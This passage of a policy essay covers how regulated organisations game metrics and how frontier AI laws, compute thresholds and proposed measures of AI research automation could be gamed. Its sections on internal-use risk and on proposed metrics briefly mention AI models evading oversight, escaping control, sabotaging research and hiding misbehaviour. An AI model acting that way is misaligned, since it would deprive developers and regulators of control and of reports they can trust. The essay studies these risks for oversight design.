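The main objection to a leverage ratio is that, on its own, it rewards risky lending. Both banks would need $3 billion, so either could switch from mortgages to business loans and earn more interest without needing extra capital. Adding the risk-weighted ratio reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If Bank A raised its capital to $3 billion, it could still swap half its mortgages for business loans, which would bring its average risk weight to 50% and its risk-weighted ratio to exactly 6%. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, found that European banks took more risk in response to the leverage ratio, but that the extra capital more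 than made up for it.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a short research brief, that simpler rules would work better. That seems right about the models they studied, but the leverage ratio is about as simple as a rule can be and would probably work badly by itself. It works when paired with the risk-weighted ratio because the two fail in different ways, the leverage ratio by ignoring risk and the risk-weighted ratio by depending on the bank's judgement.

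### Secret metrics and secret samples

If organisations don't know which metrics will count this year, they have less reason to neglect any of them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, show in a model that this uncertainty leads people to divide their effort more evenly, but also exposes them to more risk. A manager can do good work and still lose out because the regulator happened to pick a metric that doesn't reflect it.

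Keeping metrics secret or rotating them is awkward when reporting is a legal duty. An organisation can't collect data for a metric it doesn't know about, and a court may not uphold a penalty under an unpublished rule. Rotating the metrics also interrupts the trend, so the regulator can't easily tell whether anything has improved. Secrets also get out, as they did at Southern Water, where staff learned when samplers would come even though they weren't supposed to know.

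Keeping the metric public and the sample secret avoids most of these problems. In Gujarat, auditors knew exactly what the checkers would measure and that each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated. They didn't know which ones would be, so they had a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Sliding scales

A threshold gives an organisation a strong reason to move from just over to just under, and little reason to do anything else. With a sliding scale, every improvement counts a little. The regulator in Surat, where some of the audit trial took place, later tested something like this. Factories there already had devices that sent live readings of their particle emissions. The regulator moved about half of 344 factories, chosen at random, into a market where they needed a permit for every unit they emitted. A factory well below the old limit had no reason to pollute less, but in the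 market it could save money by doing so.

Factories in the market emitted 20–30% less than factories under the old limits. Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* reports that the cost of cutting pollution also fell by over 10%, and that 99% of factories in the market complied. Better measurement doesn't explain the difference, since both groups had the devices. But the market also capped total emissions and let factories trade, so the sliding scale can't explain the whole difference either.

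A sliding scale doesn't help much if there is a threshold underneath it. Chinese cities got up to 20 points for air quality in their yearly assessment. A city got the full 20 if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were, and between those values the score rose steadily:

$$\text{points} = 20 \times \frac{p - 30\%}{55\%}$$

where $p$ is the share of blue-sky days. Each extra blue-sky day was worth about 0.1 points. A city gained that by lowering one day's index from 101 to 100, but gained nothing by lowering it from 250 to 105. A score based on average pollution would have rewarded the second change far more but, like a smooth fuel-economy standard for cars, it would have made gaming harder to spot.

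### Penalties and whistleblowers

Gujarat had severe penalties for false audits long before the experiment, but they achieved little because hardly anyone checked. If a false report saves a company $10 million and the chance of detection is 2%, the fine must exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable. At a 20% chance, the threshold falls to $50 million. Governments rarely impose fines large enough to make up for weak checking. Higher pay for officials also depends on checking to be effective. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

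Whistleblowers make gaming more likely to be detected and, unlike monitor readings, can reveal intent. The US government pays private insurers more for covering sicker Medicare patients, so insurers benefit from recording extra illnesses. HHS OIG's *Spring 2026 SAR* (2026) reports two settlements worth $674 million over inflated diagnoses. Both cases began with whistleblowers' allegations.

Under the law in those cases, a successful whistleblower gets a share of the money. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that in large American companies, employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are common, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that money matters. Protection from dismissal is probably a weaker incentive, since someone who keeps their job may still lose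 friends and promotions.

### Which remedy answers which kind of gaming

| Kind of gaming | Remedy | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation enters false figures | Automatic monitors, or records it keeps for another purpose, such as payroll | Equipment needs upkeep, and records need audits |
| An auditor tries to please the client | Random assignment, central pay and repeat readings | About $1,300 per plant in Gujarat; needs several auditors |
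| The organisation picks a favourable model or definition | A cruder second metric that leaves no such choice | The second metric distorts choices too |
| Cases move into an exempt category | A count of the exempt cases beside the main figure | Legitimate exemptions can look suspicious |
| Performance improves for one day | Averages and unannounced visits | Averages hide bad days |
| A product recognises the test | Measurement in ordinary use | Conditions vary, so results are harder to compare |
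| Unmeasured work suffers | Inspectors, or weaker consequences for the metric | Inspectors are expensive, and weaker consequences reduce the pressure to improve |
| Nobody looks for failures | Protection for prompt reports, and independent searches | Some negligence goes unpunished |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, because a second measurement of the same thing shows both the gaming and the remedy's effect. It is weakest for remedies meant to protect unmeasured work, because researchers would need a good measure of that work to test them. For now, the case for reactor inspectors and report-only duties depends more on theory and accidents like Davis-Besse than on experiments.

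The studies also come from fields with hundreds or thousands of organisations or monitors, where a regulator can check only a sample. A regulator overseeing five or six companies could check every report, which deters gaming more than a 20% chance of being checked. But inspectors who spend years with the same few companies may become as reluctant to upset them as Gujarat's auditors were.

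## The numbers in current frontier AI law

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. These laws contain many exact figures, such as $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, $500 million of revenue and 72 hours to report an incident. Nearly all of them determine which companies have duties or how quickly those companies must act, and hardly any are figures that a company must calculate about itself and submit.

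The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that releases a frontier model to publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The release date is the only number on the list. A developer has to estimate its training compute to know whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to disclose the estimate. If a company files nothing, the state can't easily tell whether the company's model is small enough to be exempt.

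Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. California's lawmakers wrote in the act's findings that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But they let each company decide how to assess risk, so two companies' summaries may have little in common. The California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

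### Four laws compared

In the three states, a "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP; most duties only for large developers | Same as California | Same as California |
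| Content | Technical documentation, including compute, parameters and energy use; risk assessments | Safety framework; report on each released model; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Safety framework; report on each released model; statement of ownership and contacts |
| Frequency | Before release, then updates | At each release; internal-use summaries every three months; yearly review of framework | Same as California; ownership statement every two years | At each release; yearly review of framework |
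| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; state emergency management agency; Attorney General |
| Independent audit | No yearly audit; the code of practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

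The EU act is the only one of the four that names quantities for developers to record. They must document the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the training compute, the training time and the energy use, and give these figures to the AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply, though Meta declined to sign it. Signatories must also estimate when they expect to build a model that reaches a higher risk tier than any of their existing models.

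For a developer with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million (3% of revenue) in the EU and $1 million (0.005%) in California. The states' civil penalties apply only to large developers. In California, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents, but the state's act sets no fine for failing to do so.

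Only Illinois requires a yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework. The National Law Review explains that the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report, and that the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. But the company hires the auditor, just as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors before the reform.

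This gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks. Anyone can verify that a company broke a promise to halt a release when a test score reaches 50%, but a broken promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to verify. California and New York also penalise large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, so the same incentive exists there even without the audit.

### AI research inside the company

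Chan and colleagues criticise mandatory frameworks for either covering internal AI research poorly or naming no indicators. They cite California's act, the EU code and New York's bill before its amendment, but not the Illinois law. Their criticism is correct, though the state laws cover internal use better than readers might infer from it.

A large developer in California must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk. New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, allows a different schedule only if the regulator agrees to it.

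The main gap is that these summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which the statutes limit to large-scale harm from a model that helps to make weapons, commits serious crimes without supervision, or escapes control. Very fast AI progress doesn't count. If a company went from automating a quarter of its research to automating nearly all of it, and concluded that its models were no more likely to escape, it could report that conclusion without mentioning the change. The separate reports on new models don't fill this gap, because a company has to publish one only when it makes a model available to outsiders.

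The EU act has the opposite weakness. Its documentation includes numbers for a model's size and the resources used to build it, but not for how much research the model now does. Lawyers also disagree about how far the act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

New York may have the easiest way to add indicators. Large developers must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office", which might let the office add a metric without a new statute. But the items the law lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court might not let the office demand figures on research automation. Large developers also pay the office's running costs, which should make it easier for the office to hire people who can check developers' submissions.

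*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, also treats this as unfinished and says the state will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

### Estimating training compute

There are two common ways to estimate training compute, one based on the model and the other on the hardware:

$$C \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

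Training a model takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

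Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the total is about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At 25%, it is $9.7 \times 10^{25}$, just short of $10^{26}$. The developer knows its utilisation, but an outsider can't determine it from a photograph of the data centre.

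The European Commission's guidance accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate of training compute. A developer that used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could therefore report $8 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the EU's threshold, without breaking the guidance.

### Later training, distillation and synthetic data

The formulas are the easy part. It is harder to decide which computing belongs in the total.

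The state laws count the operations used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is extra training on narrower data, and in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. Suppose a model has used $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations at release and each update adds $5 \times 10^{24}$. The fifth update takes the total past $10^{26}$, to $1.05 \times 10^{26}$. That version is presumably a new frontier model, although it may hardly differ from the fourth. After that, the company must publish a new report only when it has "substantially modified" the model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides whether it has.

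The wording is less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. If a start-up makes small changes to a freely available model that took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, the result seems to be a frontier model. But the start-up probably isn't a frontier developer, because a frontier developer has to have used that much computing itself. Under the Commission's guidance, which is clearer, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

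*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to Mondaq. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that the March 2026 amendments removed that clause. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations on the outputs of one that took $3 \times 10^{26}$ therefore probably counts as $5 \times 10^{25}$, even if it is nearly as capable as the stronger model.

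Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. Generating it takes about two operations per parameter per token. A model that uses a trillion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens therefore performs $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twice the EU's threshold, before any training on those tokens. A recital in the EU act includes synthetic data generation in the total. The state laws don't mention it, so a developer could honestly report different figures to EU and California regulators for the same model.

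### Staying under the threshold

A developer could keep a model below $10^{26}$ by cutting the training run short, but for now it has little reason to. Going from $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ to $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ would give up about a sixth of the compute to avoid publishing some documents. If a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a worse model would probably cost the company far more than compliance.

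Companies would distill models even without the law, because distilled models are cheaper to run. A large developer that has trained one frontier model remains a large developer, so distillation can't free it from the law entirely. But it could release a distilled model without reporting on that model's risks. Another company that distilled a rival's model might never become a frontier developer.

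Stronger duties would make avoidance more attractive. If a model above the threshold needed a licence or a six-month safety review, a developer might split its training between models, leave the compute used to generate synthetic data out of its total, or estimate utilisation on the low side. Requiring every sizeable developer to report its compute, even below the threshold, would at least show a regulator how close each one is, but the current state laws don't require this.

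### Compute and capability

The $10^{26}$ figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had reached it when Biden signed the order, and Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The think tank sees no strong technical basis for the threshold, but three states have copied it.

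More training compute has usually meant a better model, but there are exceptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, found that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI released about six months earlier. OpenAI had apparently got better returns from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from building a bigger one. Models can also do better by spending longer on each question, and the compute used to answer questions after release doesn't count as training compute.

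Efficiency gains weaken the link further. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given capability in language models falls roughly threefold every year. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take $10^{25}$ in about two years, and smaller developers could then build an equally dangerous model without coming near the threshold.

The number of models above the threshold is also growing, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. So people who worry about small, dangerous models want to lower the threshold, while people who worry about burdening ordinary ones want to raise it. Both objections are reasonable because the threshold needs to fall as training gets more efficient if the law is meant to catch every model that could help make a biological weapon, but needs to rise if the law is meant to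 watch the few leading companies.

The EU presumption is easier to correct than California's definitions. A developer whose model was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission can change the threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions, but only lawmakers can change them. The department has to consider whether a company could tell in advance that a definition would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. Companies can predict training compute fairly well, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A capability threshold would be harder to plan for, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it.

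Despite all this, compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies to ask for information, because a company included by mistake only has to file some unnecessary paperwork. Using compute to decide which models are safe would be much riskier.

### Why the states added a revenue test

California's lawmakers wrote that they wanted to follow the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies." The $500 million revenue test limits the more expensive duties to companies that can afford them. Companies also keep accounts of their revenue for tax authorities and investors, so revenue is harder to fake than compute. The affiliate rule stops a large company from avoiding the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

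New York's act originally used spending instead, covering companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Spending is a better guide to what a company might have built, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product could train a frontier model while having no revenue. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumps from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028. California's lawmakers acknowledged part of the problem, writing that smaller companies' models might pose serious risks in the future and need further legislation.

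### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's AI reporting framework has no thresholds or metrics. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched it in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first round. Participation is voluntary, and companies answer 39 mostly open-ended questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how they identify risks and label AI-generated content.

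By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese and seven American. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused mostly on models. Several marked some questions as not applicable. Bogen and colleagues found that this flexibility helped very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare. Some participants in an earlier study objected to any scoring of the reports.

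If a reporting rule requires no numbers, an organisation can still make itself look better by writing at length about its strengths and briefly about everything else. Unlike bunching at a threshold, this leaves no pattern for a regulator to test. The risk summaries in California and New York have much the same weakness, although a large developer can be fined for a materially false or misleading one. Both states exempt statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so an optimistic summary usually won't lead to a fine.

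### Proposals in Washington

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It keeps the $10^{26}$ threshold but tests companies on both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million of revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion of revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Checking monthly would identify a fast-growing company sooner than the states' calendar-year test. But companies must meet both conditions, so the start-up with $5 billion and no revenue still would not count as large.

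The regulator, a new under secretary of commerce, could raise the thresholds to drop companies no longer at the frontier, but couldn't lower them to cover a smaller developer whose more efficient training had made its models dangerous.

The bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Separate verification organisations, licensed by the under secretary, would assess whether very large developers control catastrophic risk well enough. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and metrics when applying for a licence. This avoids fixing metrics in a statute that may soon be out of date. But verifiers could use different metrics, and if developers can choose their verifier, they have a reason to pick the most lenient. The bill partly guards against this, because a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out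 to be inadequately controlled. The bill also orders the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the auditors remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary.

The bill grew out of a June discussion draft with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At that point, the bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. By 1 December, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require companies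 to disclose, and submit to audits of, *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to develop new models largely without people. That would directly address the gap Chan and colleagues identified, provided the disclosure includes specified indicators and not just another summary.

A bipartisan group of senators announced a separate disclosure bill in September. Its sponsors are Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The Federal Trade Commission, which already polices deceptive business claims, would enforce the bill.

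Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which should help Trahan, but any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, could propose a reporting duty of its own.

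## Metrics from developers' own records

No law passed so far requires a developer to report how much of its research AI does. Developers already hold most of the data for such a report in their computing logs, accounts, code and staff messages. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that draw on these records, along with experiments and surveys. It came out in March, six months before the paper on an intelligence explosion with the same first author, and explains in far more detail how a company would calculate each number.

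### Fourteen metrics and a shortlist of four

The metrics fall into four families. Chan and colleagues rate each one for how easily a company could collect it and how sensitive the results would be.

| Family | Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Low |
| | People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
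| | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of their own productivity gains | High | Low |
| | AI use in high-stakes decisions (shortlisted) | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
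| | Share of AI-generated work with defects | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | AI subversion incidents (shortlisted) | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | Distribution of compute (shortlisted) | Moderate to high | High |
| | Capital share of research spending (shortlisted) | High | Moderate |
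| | Actions AI may take with or without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The paper shortlists four metrics as the most promising for confidential reports to governments. Companies with good test scores tend to publish them anyway, to attract customers and recruits. They are much less likely to volunteer how they divide up their computing, so a duty to report this would add the most information.

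Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect these figures as industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets. But suppose that, of five equally large companies, four use 10% of their computing on AI agents that do research and the fifth uses 50%. The regulator would see an industry average of 18% and would not know that one company is at 50%.

The count of subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to sabotage research or hide its misbehaviour, has the same weaknesses as any count of failures. The other three shortlisted metrics have different weaknesses.

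### AI's part in high-stakes decisions

Whenever a company launches a large training run, divides computing between teams or releases a model, the staff involved would fill in a short survey. They would tick whether AI had:

- generated the options that people chose from;
- supplied analysis;
- drafted the memo;
- made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes;
- flagged a risk that changed the decision.

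They would also rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe any human oversight of it. The company could attach the survey to its existing sign-off forms.

The answers are subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The list of decisions looks even easier to manipulate. If people adopt an AI system's recommendation in 12 of 20 major decisions, the figure is 60%. The company could lower it to 25% by adding 40 minor decisions, only three of which followed AI recommendations. A manager could also move a launch date by a day and count that as a significant change.

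A regulator could limit this by choosing which decisions the survey covers and checking a random sample of surveys against the memos and chat logs behind them. The survey still wouldn't measure the quality of the decisions, so it would overstate useful automation at a company that lets AI make bad ones.

### Where the computing goes

The second metric breaks down a company's computing, measured in FLOP, into training, evaluation, experiments, *internal inference* and serving customers. Internal inference means running finished models inside the company, for example as coding or research agents. If it grows faster than the computing that serves customers, the company is probably automating more of its research and not just getting bigger. The data should be good, because computing is expensive and companies plan its use months ahead.

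Sorting the jobs into categories is harder. If a model does reinforcement learning on a real research problem, the same computing trains the model and gets research done. One company could reasonably log it as training and another as internal inference. A company that wanted to look less automated would choose training.

The share of compute used for research also depends on the unit. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chip-hours to serve customers on old chips and 100,000 for research on new chips that are three times as fast. Research then accounts for 50% of the chip-hours but 75% of the operations.

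In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a scheme for public disclosure. Each company would keep a database of all its computing, including details such as each job's hours and chip type, and publish the share that goes to each use. In their illustration, research on making models more capable takes 66% of computing in normal times and 20% under an agreed slowdown.

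They don't trust their own basic method to verify such a slowdown, because companies would then be under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could still keep the error at about 6%. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests preparing thresholds for automated research past which companies would have an incentive to move resources away from the riskiest work. Compute figures that companies only have to report might be accurate enough to show a trend but too easy to manipulate once such a threshold depended on them.

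### The capital share

The *capital share* is the simplest of the four to calculate:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Companies already track both, and tax rules define research spending in a fairly standard way. But many tax systems reward companies for research, which already encourages them to interpret that definition broadly.

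The share can also move a long way with no change in automation. These examples start from a company that spends $2.1 billion on computing and $0.9 billion on staff, and has no other research costs:

| Change | Compute | Staff | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion | 70% |
| Company counts $0.3 billion of contractors as research staff | $2.1 billion | $1.2 billion | 64% |
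| Price of compute halves | $1.05 billion | $0.9 billion | 54% |
| Company leaves out $0.3 billion of staff pay in shares | $2.1 billion | $0.6 billion | 78% |
| Company adds a $1 billion training run | $3.1 billion | $0.9 billion | 78% |

A company could count contractors to look less automated, or leave out stock awards to impress investors. A regulator could settle both questions with a definition. The price of compute is a harder problem because it changes every year and a company that owns its chips may record a lower cost than one that rents them from a cloud provider. If prices fell, the company might also buy twice as much computing for the same money, and the share would stay at 70%.

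More seriously, the capital share doesn't separate computing that trains models from computing that runs them as researchers. Suppose $0.3 billion of the original $2.1 billion pays for research agents. If the company triples that to $0.9 billion and cuts spending on training and experiments by the same amount, agents go from 10% of research spending to 30%, but the capital share stays at 70%.

Combining it with the distribution of compute would help, as the March paper recommends. The split of research spending that Chan and colleagues ask for in their September paper would help more, because it shows research agents separately. Economists also need that split to estimate whether extra research effort would speed up AI progress or run into diminishing returns.

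### Shares of code

Companies already publish some of their own figures. On an earnings call about the last quarter of 2025, Google's parent company said AI generated 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's figure for the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

The two figures are not comparable enough to show that Anthropic had automated 30 percentage points more of its work. Their dates are months apart. Google's figure covers *new* code and Anthropic's covers *approved* code, so a draft that an engineer threw away might count in one but not the other. Google also employs many engineers on search, maps and advertising, so its figure describes a general software company more than an AI laboratory. Each company measured its own code, and Google announced its figure to investors, who presumably prefer a high one.

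Companies also have to decide who wrote a line that AI drafted and an engineer corrected. Chan and colleagues mention a proposal by Cursor, a maker of coding software, for a standard way to label AI-generated code. Labels would make the shares easier to compare but wouldn't make them more meaningful. If an engineer writes 1,000 lines and asks AI for another 4,000 lines of routine tests, AI has written 80% of the code, even though the engineer has done as much work as before. A company could also raise its share by letting AI write long-winded code, which is quick to produce but hard to maintain.

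### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, the company released Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a more ambitious figure. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the levels that matter most:

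| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | AL3 and above: over 90% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, plans the work, then develops, tests and deploys the solution | None |

The share of work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but the size of that rise depends on where the scale puts the line between collaborating and leading. At least 64% of the work was still at AL3 in August. If much of it is close to the line, a modest improvement in the model could raise this share by another 20 or 30 points.

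Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate the work. Both choices could bias the result. A task that an AI agent finishes alone may leave fewer messages than one that several engineers discuss, which would make the index too low. A model might also give AI too much credit for joint work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is a risk and that there is no standard method. Independent engineers could measure the bias by rating a random sample of the same records, much as colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the pollution readings.

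The size of a task also matters. Suppose Claude leads 26 out of 100 tasks and people lead the other 74. If each of Claude's tasks would take a person two hours and each of the others takes eight, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the work measured in hours.

Anthropic thinks other labs could reproduce the index and third parties could validate it (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). For now, Anthropic alone has published four measures of how far it has automated its work: "over 80%", "over 90%", "26%" and "none", all for the same summer or just before it. Each may be accurate, and a company can choose the one that suits its audience.

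Readers also lose track of definitions quickly. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research, and about 12% of the part driven by AI. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported this as 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". Safety monitoring is a different activity, and the company's total computing is much larger than what it uses for AI research.

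The 6% figure comes from one week in July. A one-week sample is reasonable for a first attempt, but if companies knew the week in advance, they could schedule their safety experiments for then, just as banks arrange their balance sheets for the last day of a quarter. Anthropic calls the figure conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on staff than on computing power.

### Figures from OpenAI

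OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update, which runs to October 2026, estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These are success rates, so they don't show the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. They also depend on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. If their tasks were split evenly between those two jobs, they would succeed 52% of the time. Raising monitoring to four-fifths of the tasks would increase that to 68%, even if the agents got no better at either job.

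OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. At the prices it charges customers, the median researcher's usage reached $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A price cut would lower this figure even if usage stayed the same, just as cheaper chips lower the capital share.

OpenAI measures its safety work by researchers' time, and the workweeks they documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. Anthropic's share of computing and OpenAI's growth in workweeks are both sensible metrics, but they don't show which company does more for safety.

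### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

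Both figures could be right. Suppose a project needs 60 days of staff work and 40 days of waiting for experiments. If the staff work 12 times as fast, their part takes 5 days and the whole project takes 45 days instead of 100, which is about 2.2 times as fast. The baselines also differ, since staff compared working with AI to working without it, while researchers in early 2025 already had some AI. People are also not very good at estimating their own productivity. A regulator that relied on the staff survey alone might badly overestimate how fast the company was moving.

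Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company did so because the material was commercially sensitive and because publishing it might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is convenient for Anthropic but fair, and it applies to any detailed public report on research automation. A confidential report to a government would avoid most of the problem if the government could keep it secret.

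Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine it.

### Quarterly filings to the government

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a plan for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which ARI published in August 2026. It would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report on research automation every quarter, much as public companies file accounts. The blueprint names these measures:

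| What the developer reports | How the blueprint treats it |
|---|---|
| Share of compute devoted to autonomous work, in each category of research | A main, auditable measure |
| Share of autonomous outputs that a human examines | An auditable measure, reported alongside the oversight test |
| Researcher-equivalent hours | A supplement, because companies estimate it themselves |
| State of human review | A four-part test of meaningful oversight |

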